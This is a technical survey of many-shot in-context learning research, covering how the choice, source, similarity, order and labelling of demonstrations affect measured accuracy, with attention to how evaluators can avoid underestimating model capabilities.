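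If a few demonstrations do most of the work, a longer random prompt can help simply because it is more likely to include them. Suppose a pool of N demonstrations contains m influential ones. The chance that a random draw of n includes at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The table uses a pool of 200 with 5 influential demonstrations.

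| Demonstrations drawn | At least one influential | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 41% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 77% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 150 | 99.9% | 23% |

Suppose a prompt scores 90% with at least one influential demonstration and 60% with none. Averaged over many random draws, accuracy would rise from 67% with 10 demonstrations to 89% with 100. The average would look like gradual learning, even though every prompt scored either 60% or 90%. An evaluator can tell the two apart by plotting each draw separately. The scores would all rise together if the model were learning gradually, but they would form two groups if accuracy depended on whether a draw happened to include an influential demonstration.

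The same arithmetic applies to null results. A single random prompt with 10 demonstrations would miss all five influential ones 77% of the time. Ten separate prompts of that size would together have a 93% chance of including at least one influential demonstration, nearly as high as one prompt with 100. But if a task needs all five in the same prompt, even a prompt with 100 demonstrations would almost always miss at least one.

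### Choosing a few and writing more

Wan and colleagues used their analysis to design BRIDGE, a procedure that alternates between choosing a small set of demonstrations and using that set to write a larger one.

The *optimise* step searches for a good subset of the pool. It first tests 16 random subsets and fits a Gaussian process to the results. It then uses the fitted model to pick another subset, tests it, refits and repeats until it has tested 32 in total. The search favours subsets that look likely to beat the best one so far, but also gives some weight to small size. Smaller sets are less likely to be tuned to the validation questions, and they give the language model less to copy in the next step. Finally, the search keeps the subset with the highest accuracy.

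In the *generate* step, the model answers all 75 labelled questions again, this time with the chosen subset in its prompt. The correctness filter removes the incorrect responses, and the remaining ones replace the old pool. The model usually solves more questions than it did without demonstrations, and it writes new rationales for those it had already solved. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average pool grew from 51 demonstrations to 65 after two rounds. Two rounds take about 5,000 model answers per task, nearly all in the optimise steps.

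The table gives average accuracy on the 16 tasks. The optimise columns use only the chosen subset as demonstrations, while the last column uses the whole regenerated pool.

| Model | Reinforced prompt | First optimise | Second optimise | Second generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.3% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Large | 84.8% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 82.8% |
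| Mistral NeMo | 60.3% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |

Rewriting the rationales without selecting any demonstrations was less effective. After two such rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 82.4% and Flash 80.7%.

The Mistral models did worse with the full regenerated pool than with the chosen subset. NeMo's score fell 8.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. A third optimise step then raised it to 70.1%. An evaluator who filled NeMo's prompt with every correct rationale would have underestimated the model by about ten points.

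Most of the gain from the first optimise step on Gemini 1.5 Pro came from one task, tracking shuffled objects, in which the model follows seven items through a series of swaps. It scored 62.3% with 58 demonstrations and 95.8% with just two of them. The other 15 tasks gained an average of only 0.4 points from this step. After two full rounds, the gains were much more widespread, averaging 5.7 points on those 15 tasks.

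The tracking result also shows a limit of the inclusion argument. The two useful demonstrations were already among the 58, so the others must have weakened their effect. Adding demonstrations can bring in harmful ones by chance as well as helpful ones, which would explain why accuracy levels off or falls on some tasks.

Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the Gaussian process. Trying 32 random subsets in each optimise step and keeping the best brought Gemini 1.5 Pro to 84.8% after two rounds and Flash to 83.0%. An evaluator without a Gaussian process can still test a few dozen subsets of different sizes.

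Gains outside BIG-Bench Hard were smaller. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Wan and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.8% to 64.7% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and from 69.9% to 73.3% on GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into grade-school word problems. On BIRD, where the model writes database queries, a prompt with handwritten examples scored 60.1%. Adding self-written examples lowered this to 59.1%, and two rounds of BRIDGE raised it to 62.0% using 128 labelled questions. Fine-tuning the same model gave 61.3% with 4,096 labelled questions and 63.8% with all 9,428.

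### Whether selection still matters in long prompts

Golchin and colleagues argue that selecting demonstrations by some criterion matters less as their number grows, until selected demonstrations are no better than random ones. Bertsch and colleagues also found little benefit from selection in most long prompts, as did Baek and colleagues.

These findings conflict with BRIDGE less than they seem to, because the selection methods differ. Similarity and diversity methods select demonstrations by their text, while BRIDGE selects a set by the accuracy it produces. Selecting by similarity or diversity gave no overall benefit even in fairly short prompts. When Wan and colleagues selected 10 or 25 demonstrations this way, average accuracy across their 16 tasks was between 78.4% and 78.8%, slightly below the 79.6% of the full reinforced prompt.

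In *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of 50 demonstrations from a pool of 1,500 made a large difference. Like Wan and colleagues, they tested random subsets. They scored each demonstration by averaging the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the correct answers, over all the subsets that included that demonstration. The final prompt contained the 50 demonstrations with the lowest average loss. To reduce the computation, they trained small networks to compress each subset into 16 token-sized pieces. Using the full text instead changed average accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the compression did not cause the gain.

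The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a third number. In coin flips, it reads a description of a series of flips and gives the final outcome. In graph edges, it decides whether a network contains a particular link.

| Task | Random | Most similar | BRIDGE | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
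| Sentiment of movie reviews | 74.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Sentiment of lines of poetry | 57.3% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| Modular addition | 53.2% | 60.3% | 70.8% | 81.8% |
| Coin flips | 55.3% | 45.5% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| Graph edges | 48.9% | 58.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |

Coin flips and graph edges each have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen scored close to that on both tasks with random demonstrations, but over 80% with 50 different demonstrations. An evaluator using only random demonstrations could easily have reported that the model lacked these abilities. On coin flips, choosing similar demonstrations would have made that mistake more likely.

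Such large gaps may be specific to small models. Random demonstrations also did unusually badly on movie reviews here, far worse than when Xiao and colleagues gave a larger model only four of them. Stronger models leave less room for improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% on three of the 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with the plain reinforced prompt, and BRIDGE raised its average by less than four points.

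The type of task probably matters too. In many reasoning tasks, one good solution can show a procedure that works for every question. After the second optimise step, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100% on tracking shuffled objects with a single demonstration. A single demonstration could not do this for Banking-77, because it would show only one of the 77 labels. In translation, each sentence pair can supply words that the others lack, and Wan and colleagues note that translation accuracy tends to keep rising with more pairs.

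Selection also has less effect when the prompt uses most of the pool. Once the prompt includes every demonstration, all selection methods produce the same set, and the remaining choices are which demonstrations to leave out and which to repeat. Golchin and colleagues tested this on geometric shapes, logical deduction and a third BIG-Bench Hard task, using pools of 100. They kept the prompt at 100 demonstrations but filled some places with the ones most similar to the question, even if that meant repeating them. The best mixtures scored about 3–6% higher than using the whole pool once. Although Golchin and colleagues find that selection matters less as prompts get longer, they still found a benefit on two of the tasks where Wan and colleagues had found influential demonstrations.

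A low score from one random draw of demonstrations is therefore much weaker evidence on a reasoning task than on a labelling task with hundreds of demonstrations. The evaluator should test several subsets, including small ones, then measure the best one on new questions.

### What the correctness filter leaves out

The filter removes the questions that are hardest for the model. In a BIG-Bench Hard task that involves completing a sequence of brackets, Gemini 1.5 Pro at first solved only 15 of the 75 labelled questions, so the reinforced prompt had 15 demonstrations. After two rounds of BRIDGE, the pool had 59 demonstrations, and test accuracy had risen from 55.5% to 77.5%.

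Wan and colleagues tested how much these recovered questions mattered by running BRIDGE only on questions the model had solved at the start. After two rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 83.1%, compared with 87.1% for the full procedure. On the 15 tasks other than tracking shuffled objects, the gain over the reinforced prompt was 5.7 points with the full procedure and 1.4 with the restricted one, so most of the improvement on those tasks depended on questions that the first filter had removed. Those questions may be more instructive, or the restricted prompts may have been too short.

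Letting the model try each question several times can keep difficult questions in the set. If it has a 5% chance of solving a question, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one success. But a model guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of getting the right answer at least once in ten attempts, so repeated attempts also let in more rationales that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

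Another option is to show the model the correct answer and ask it to write a rationale that leads there. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) uses this approach because it needs only one attempt per question. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, it kept all 75 questions but did slightly worse than filtering on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 6.4 points worse on Flash. The results on Flash varied widely by task. Accuracy on movie recommendations was 92.0%, compared with 67.0% for the filtered prompt, but accuracy on tracking shuffled objects was only 32.8%, compared with 92.2%. An evaluator who used only one of these methods could badly misjudge the model on one of these tasks.

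Demonstrations are harder still to select for behaviours without a correct answer, such as flattery. A program can check whether an answer is in kelvin, but a person or a classifier would have to decide which responses show flattery, and any they wrongly accepted would end up in the prompt as demonstrations.

A rare behaviour may leave the evaluator with no demonstrations. If a model shows it in 0.1% of answers, 600 questions will produce 0.6 usable responses on average. Reinforced in-context learning then has almost nothing to start from, and the evaluator needs demonstrations from another source.

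The optimise step has a similar problem. If no subset elicits the behaviour, all subsets score zero and the search can't rank them. A graded measure such as loss or NLL can still separate them, so the scoring method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues is better suited to rare behaviours, provided the evaluator has access to token probabilities.

Wan and colleagues tried a partial solution for demonstrations they could not check directly. They had 100 English sentences with reference translations into Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, and 50 without. Gemini 1.5 Pro translated the 50, and they then selected the translations that most helped the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences with references. On a 100-point measure of character overlap with the reference translations, Flash scored 37.8 with the 100 reference pairs alone, 38.5 with all 50 new translations added, and up to 39.3 after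 selection. The gain is small and comes from one language pair. An elicitation test could similarly keep the unchecked demonstrations that make the behaviour more likely on a few questions where the evaluator can recognise it reliably.

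## Human, self-written and stronger-model reasoning compared

When a model can't write enough usable rationales of its own, an evaluator can take them from the dataset, where people usually wrote them, or ask a stronger model to write them. Tsz Ting Chung and colleagues compared these sources on reasoning tasks in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a rationale. They also tested whether choosing similar questions helps and whether the order of the demonstrations matters.

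Their mathematics questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from MATH, which is divided into subjects such as geometry and number theory. They also used DetectiveQA, in which the model answers questions about detective novels by reasoning from evidence in the story. They stopped at 128 demonstrations because rationales take up so much of the context window. One geometry demonstration is about 30 times as long as one from Banking-77.

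Four of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5). The other four were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). With dataset rationales, the instruction-tuned models' results were unstable as the prompt grew, and even Llama-3.3-70B sometimes got worse. The reasoning models mostly improved. On geometry, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter.

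When the researchers switched off its reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored only 65.8% on geometry with the same 128 demonstrations. An evaluator who tested the model only without reasoning would have missed most of what the longer prompt could elicit.

### Who wrote the rationales

The researchers had the model under test attempt each training question ten times. They built one set from attempts with correct final answers and another from attempts with wrong ones. The Qwen3 models made too few mistakes to fill a wrong-answer set, so the researchers used those models' first attempt at each question, whether right or wrong. They also gave weaker models rationales written by a stronger one.

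Chung and colleagues report that self-written rationales worked best, even when their final answers were wrong, and that the advantage shrank in stronger models. The table shows results from their rerun of part of the comparison, which used a new sample of demonstrations and averaged over five random orders. The self-written rationales from Llama all had wrong answers, while those from the Qwen3 models were first attempts.

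| Model and task | Demonstrations | Dataset | Self-written | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.5% | 83.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 32 | 85.2% | 87.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 64 | 88.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 128 | 86.9% | 88.5% | 81.2% |
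| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 16 | 86.3% | 89.3% | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 128 | 91.2% | 94.4% | not tested |

Self-written rationales had a higher average than dataset rationales in all 16 comparisons, which also included Qwen2.5-14B, although the smallest gap was only 0.15 points.

The claim that stronger models gain less from writing their own rationales held up less well. Averaged over the four prompt lengths, Qwen3-14B gained 3.7 points and the weaker Qwen3-8B gained 1.8. The instruction-tuned models did fit the claim, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.7 points on average and Qwen2.5-14B gained 2.1, but those two models differ in family as well as strength. A program also extracted the final answers, so part of Llama's gain could come from a clearer answer layout.

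Qwen3-8B did better with rationales from the stronger Qwen3-14B than with its own at 16 and 32 demonstrations, but scored more than seven points lower with them at 128. An evaluator who chose the source by testing short prompts would therefore have picked the worse one for the longest prompt.

Chung and colleagues' explanation is that a model can more easily follow reasoning close to what it would have written itself. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning, where training on examples changes the model's weights. Gemma-2-9B learned more from rationales written by a larger Gemma model than from correct human ones, even when the larger model's answers were wrong. It learned the most from human solutions that the larger model had paraphrased without adding details.

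Paraphrasing lowered the perplexity of the human solutions only from 3.996 to 3.873. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, so the difference is about 0.03 nats per token. With such a small change, it is hard to attribute the benefit of paraphrasing to lower perplexity alone, since paraphrasing could also have made the solutions clearer or more uniform. An evaluator with access to token probabilities could test whether lower perplexity helps in prompts by measuring the tested model's NLL per token on each set of rationales and checking whether the set with the lowest NLL works best.

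Wrong answers may still do harm. The reruns compared wrong self-written rationales with human ones, and a wrong attempt can work better than an unfamiliar solution but worse than a correct attempt by the same model. Wan and colleagues found that filtering rationales for correctness raised accuracy. However, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that rationales with correct answers but unreliable steps, which can pass such a filter, lower accuracy when they appear in a prompt.

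### One rationale repeated throughout the prompt

If wrong rationales can help, the model may be ignoring their content and learning only from the questions and answers. Chung and colleagues tested this on geometry by keeping every question and final answer but replacing every rationale with the one from the first demonstration, so that nearly every rationale belonged to a different problem.

| Model | Rationales | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
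|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 57.62% | 67.01% |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 57.62% | 65.76% |
| Qwen3-14B | Matching | 66.17% | 73.07% |
| Qwen3-14B | Swapped | 67.01% | 70.56% |

The swap did not lower scores with 16 demonstrations. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 2.5 points and Qwen3-8B's by 1.3. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learn procedures from the rationales.

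With swapped rationales, Qwen3-8B kept most of the improvement from a longer prompt, and Qwen3-14B kept about half. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with matching rationales and 8.1 with swapped ones, while Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.5. A large share of the benefit must therefore come from the questions and answers alone, or simply from the prompt's length.

The losses are small. On the 479-problem geometry test, they amount to 12 problems for Qwen3-14B and six for Qwen3-8B. A score near 72% on a test of that size has a standard error of about two points. Comparing prompts on the same problems reduces the error, but one run per prompt is still weak evidence for differences this small.

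### Similar wording and different methods

On labelling tasks, choosing demonstrations that resemble the test question usually helps in short prompts and does little harm in long ones. To test whether this also holds for reasoning, Chung and colleagues built two prompts for each test question, one from the most similar training questions and one from the least similar. They measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each question's meaning. Both prompts kept the dataset's rationales.

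On average across five models, the similar set beat the dissimilar one on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the similar set did worse than the dissimilar set or the original set, which was not chosen by retrieval. The pattern was the same for reasoning and instruction-tuned models.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. The test question describes a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90° and divides it into two pieces, and the model must find the length of one of them. The longest side is 100, so the triangle's area gives a length of 48 for the dividing line. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the answer, 64.

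Like the test question, the retrieved question begins "In the diagram", names several right-angled triangles and asks for a length. But its triangles have angles of 60°, so its solution only halves 24 twice to get 6. The test triangle has no 60° angle, and halving one of its sides gives a wrong answer. The two questions share vocabulary and subject but not the method of solution, which is the useful part of a demonstration.

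In labelling tasks, inputs with similar wording usually need the same answer. For example, two customers who describe a broken card in similar words probably need the same label, and the model has to supply only that label.

Other studies also found similarity to be a poor guide here, though not always a harmful one. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, similarity retrieval significantly beat random choice in only one of 12 comparisons on reasoning tasks. Bertsch and colleagues found that retrieval sometimes did worse than random choice when the model had to generate text instead of choosing a label.

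In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found clearer harm with far fewer demonstrations. They gave five open reasoning models up to three worked solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1, to similar questions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by about 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. The exact figures are uncertain because the competition has only 30 questions. But three demonstrations also lowered accuracy by 4–8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

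Wang and colleagues attribute the losses partly to copying, but one of their main examples doesn't support this. In a question about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The paper treats this as an error carried over from a demonstration, but the conclusion is correct. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, which with these digits can only be zero.

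In a more convincing example, the question forbids anyone in a row of chairs from having neighbours on both sides. After seeing a demonstration about adjacent pairs, the model instead forbade any two people from sitting next to each other. In another test, the researchers let a model write its reasoning with a demonstration in view, then removed the demonstration before the model gave its final answer. Accuracy improved but stayed below its level without demonstrations, so much of the damage probably occurred during the reasoning.

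These losses seem to conflict with the gains that Chung and colleagues saw in reasoning models, but Wang and colleagues used harder questions, longer solutions and similarity retrieval. Performance could also drop with the first few demonstrations and still rise between 16 and 128. The baseline without demonstrations and the random comparison set therefore matter for reasoning models too.

### Whether order matters more in longer prompts

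Random reordering matters less as the prompt grows on classification tasks, but Chung and colleagues report the opposite on reasoning tasks when prompts include rationales. When they put the same demonstrations in five random orders, the standard deviation of accuracy generally grew with the number of demonstrations in both types of model.

Their reruns show a less consistent trend. Across ten combinations of model, task and rationale source, the standard deviation rose between the shortest and longest prompts in five and fell in five. The source may matter, because the standard deviation rose in three of the four combinations with dataset rationales and fell in three of the four with self-written ones.

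The largest spread across demonstration orders was in Llama-3.1-8B, whose geometry score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points with 32 dataset rationales, compared with 1.1 when the rationales were its own. For the Qwen3 models, the standard deviation never exceeded 1.5 points with either dataset or self-written rationales.

Five orders are too few to measure a change in spread precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from five results has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The rise for Qwen3-8B with dataset rationales, from 0.8 to 1.4 points, is well within that uncertainty. Qwen3's developers also recommend sampling its answers randomly, so scores would vary somewhat even if the order never changed.

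Baek and colleagues had found no effect of order on reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was between 64.1% and 65.0% whether the demonstrations were in random order or sorted by similarity in either direction. Their standard prompts contained questions and answers without rationales, which may explain the disagreement with Chung and colleagues. They also compared averages for three ordering rules, which can be the same even if particular orders do much better or worse. Chung and colleagues measured the spread among individual orders.

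Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separated the effect of order from the effect of selection in short prompts. They built ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations for each task and tested each set in ten orders. The average standard deviation was 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 across sets. An evaluator who tries several sets but only one order would therefore miss a source of variation nearly as large as the choice of set.

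In those short prompts, mathematics was no more sensitive to order than classification. The standard deviation across orders was 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, compared with 1.7 to 2.7 on the five classification datasets. These results are compatible with an effect that appears only in longer prompts, but they don't independently support one. The best order for GSM8K did no better than an average random order on MATH, and vice versa, so an evaluator can't reuse one good order for every test.

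### Arranging demonstrations along a smooth path

Chung and colleagues suspected that some orders work better because each demonstration leads gradually to the next, as in a textbook. To measure this, they embedded each whole demonstration, including its rationale and answer, as a point eᵢ. An order then traces a path through the points, and the turning angle at demonstration i is

θᵢ = arccos [ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖) ]

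The curvature of the order is the sum of these angles. If three demonstrations lie on a straight line at positions 0, 1 and 2, the order 0, 1, 2 has zero curvature because the path never turns. The order 0, 2, 1 has a curvature of 180° because the path reverses direction at position 2.

Among random orders of 128 mathematics demonstrations, accuracy tended to be lower when curvature was higher. The overall correlation was r = −0.547, and the values for geometry, number theory and probability ranged from −0.468 to −0.628. If the relation were linear, curvature would account for about 30% of the variation in accuracy. But the researchers drew only five orders of each demonstration set, and with five points, a correlation this large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if curvature and accuracy were unrelated. Pooling results across tasks and models reduces this problem, though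 results that share an order are not independent.

Curvature is also a doubtful explanation for growing order effects. Chung and colleagues suggest that longer random orders are more likely to contain sharp jumps. But in a space with many dimensions, the typical turning angle between randomly ordered points is about 120°, because a step out to one point is usually followed by a step back toward the middle. An order with more turns should have an average angle closer to that value, so long random orders should differ less from one another in average curvature than short ones.

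The researchers also built smooth orders deliberately. Since they could not check every order, they gave each possible step from demonstration i to j a cost:

cost(i, j) = distance(i, j) + turn(i, j)

The distance is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The turn term uses the demonstration nearest the midpoint of the step from i to j, and measures how sharply the path would have to turn to visit it next. The term is highest when the step skips over a demonstration lying directly between i and j. A standard route-planning method then takes under a minute to find a path through all the points that keeps distance and turning low. Despite its name, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection only reorders a given set of demonstrations.

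Chung and colleagues compared smooth orders of the demonstrations with the original orders on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B, using three tasks and four prompt lengths. The smooth order scored higher in 18 of the 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The average gain was 1.6 points, and the largest was 5.4, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. Four of the five losses were on number theory, where scores were already high. On DetectiveQA, no gain exceeded 2.6 points, or about four questions.

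A smooth order also places related demonstrations next to each other, which might help by itself. As a control, the researchers kept the distance term but reversed the turn term, so neighbouring demonstrations stayed close but the path turned as sharply as possible. The table compares the orders, using a second embedding model for both constructed paths.

| Task and model | Order | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
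|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | Original | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | Smooth | 80.4% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | High curvature | 72.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 74.5% |
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | Original | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | Smooth | 66.6% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 74.3% |
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | High curvature | 66.4% | 66.8% | 66.6% | 71.8% |
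| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | Original | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | Smooth | 88.2% | 91.5% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | High curvature | 85.7% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | Original | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | Smooth | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | High curvature | 79.3% | 84.4% | 84.3% | 90.4% |

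The smooth order beat the high-curvature order in all 16 cells, which is better evidence that curvature itself matters than the correlation is. The smooth order's advantage over the original order is less certain, because it scored lower than the original in five cells. On geometry, Qwen3-14B did slightly better with the high-curvature order than with the original at 16, 32 and 64 demonstrations. Smoothness can't explain that result, but grouping related demonstrations might, or the original order may have been a poor one by chance.

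The average gap between the smooth and high-curvature orders shrank as prompts grew, from 4.1 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.8 with 128. If order mattered more in longer prompts, this gap should probably have widened. Testing several random orders is sensible for prompts with rationales, but the evidence that longer prompts require testing more orders is weak.

### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

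Even a set of flawless demonstrations can make a model less accurate. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of a demonstration by removing it and measuring the change in error:

usefulness of i = error without i − error with i

A negative value means that the demonstration does harm. Nothing in this definition depends on whether its answer is right.

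Their simplest test used 32 demonstrations of movie-review classification. They edited some of the reviews to reverse their meaning, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise for a film, and changed the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. The table shows average accuracy on unedited reviews over 100 random draws.

| Model | No demonstrations | None edited | All edited |
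|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 99.9% or more | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

Scores for most of the largest models barely changed, but Llama-2-70B fell from 100.0% to 87.6%. Confusion about the task can't explain most of the drop in scores, because Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1% when the researchers replaced all the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

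A mismatch between the demonstrations and the final questions explains the results better. When Qiu and colleagues edited the test reviews in the same way as the demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 88.7% with edited demonstrations and 48.0% with unedited ones. The model scored 93.6% with no demonstrations, so the unedited ones were harmful in that test. Most other models also did better with matching demonstrations, but Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B did worse.

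The researchers found smaller losses on logic problems with eight demonstrations. They added distracting facts to the demonstration questions and shuffled the premises, leaving the rationales and answers unchanged. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 74.5% to 67.6%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell by only half a point. On complex mathematics problems, irrelevant numbers in all 16 demonstrations cut Llama-2-7B's score from 50.5% to 28.2% but did not lower the scores of the two larger Llama-2 models.

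The position of the edited demonstrations changed the size of the effect in small models, though not in a consistent direction. With 28 of the 32 movie reviews edited, Llama-2-7B did worst when the edited reviews came last, next to the final question, while Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first.

These prompts were short by many-shot standards, and the researchers designed the edits to mislead. A few hundred varied demonstrations might dilute the effect, or a quirk shared by all of them might strengthen it. An evaluator can check for such a quirk by writing some final questions in the style of the demonstrations and others in a different style. If the behaviour appears only with the first group, its absence from the second is due to the mismatch in style and is weak evidence about what the model can do.

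## Gold, random and self-predicted labels in base models

Demonstrations can raise a model's accuracy even if their answers are wrong, and correct demonstrations can lower it. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible answers. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most models still scored clearly higher than without demonstrations.

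Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3–16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5–16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Demonstrations without labels did about as badly as no demonstrations, or worse. The researchers concluded that demonstrations mainly show what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out, and that the model already learned in training how texts relate to answers.

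Their averages include some large losses. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Labels that were always wrong lowered its score by nearly 10 points across five classification datasets.

### Showing a format and settling the task

A demonstration can show the format, including the kind of text, the allowed answers and where the answer goes. It can also show which task the evaluator means when several rules would fit the same texts and answers. If a prompt labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", those words leave little doubt about the task, even when the labels are assigned at random. If the labels are "A" and "B", the rule could concern sentiment, length or the reviewer's age, and only correct labels can show which.

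Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested these two roles separately on 16 classification datasets. A model given random labels in ordinary words can recognise a familiar task but learn nothing new from them. To test learning from the pairs, the researchers removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, changing which number stood for which class from prompt to prompt. Accuracy with random labels stayed mostly flat with larger models and longer prompts. Accuracy with numbers rose with both, and with 32 demonstrations the largest models scored well above their accuracy with random labels.

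Gold labels also outperformed random ones by a wider margin in larger models with more demonstrations. The small drops in performance that Min and colleagues found with random labels therefore partly reflect their short prompts and mostly small models, and are a poor guide to prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

Random labels also have to vary. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight demonstrations that paired descriptions with the label "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat" and the final question described a dog, accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were made-up words such as "foo" and "vex", the four models tested gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

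Answering "cat" after eight "cat" labels reasonably continues the pattern, so these failures don't show that the models can't recognise a dog. A single "dog" label among the eight raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%. In short random prompts, all the labels can match by chance. With two possible labels, this happens 12.5% of the time with four random draws and less than 1% of the time with eight. Matching labels also make positive results harder to interpret, because a model that answers "yes" after demonstrations that all end in "yes" may only be repeating the label.

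### Searching for labels that predict one another

Neither random labels nor a base model's own predictions require human effort, but only the predictions carry some information about the inputs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method for turning these predictions into a full set of labels.

The experiments used four tasks that ask for a true-or-false judgement. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two assistant responses is more helpful and harmless. In the Gender dataset, it judges which of two blog posts a man probably wrote.

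ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. To calculate the first part, the program hides one label, shows the model all the other examples as demonstrations and records the log-probability of the hidden label. It does this for every example, and Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. The second part counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as "True" for two different answers to the same problem. The weight α starts at 50.

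The contradictions matter because labels would be easy to predict if they were all "True". When the researchers removed contradictions from the score on Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

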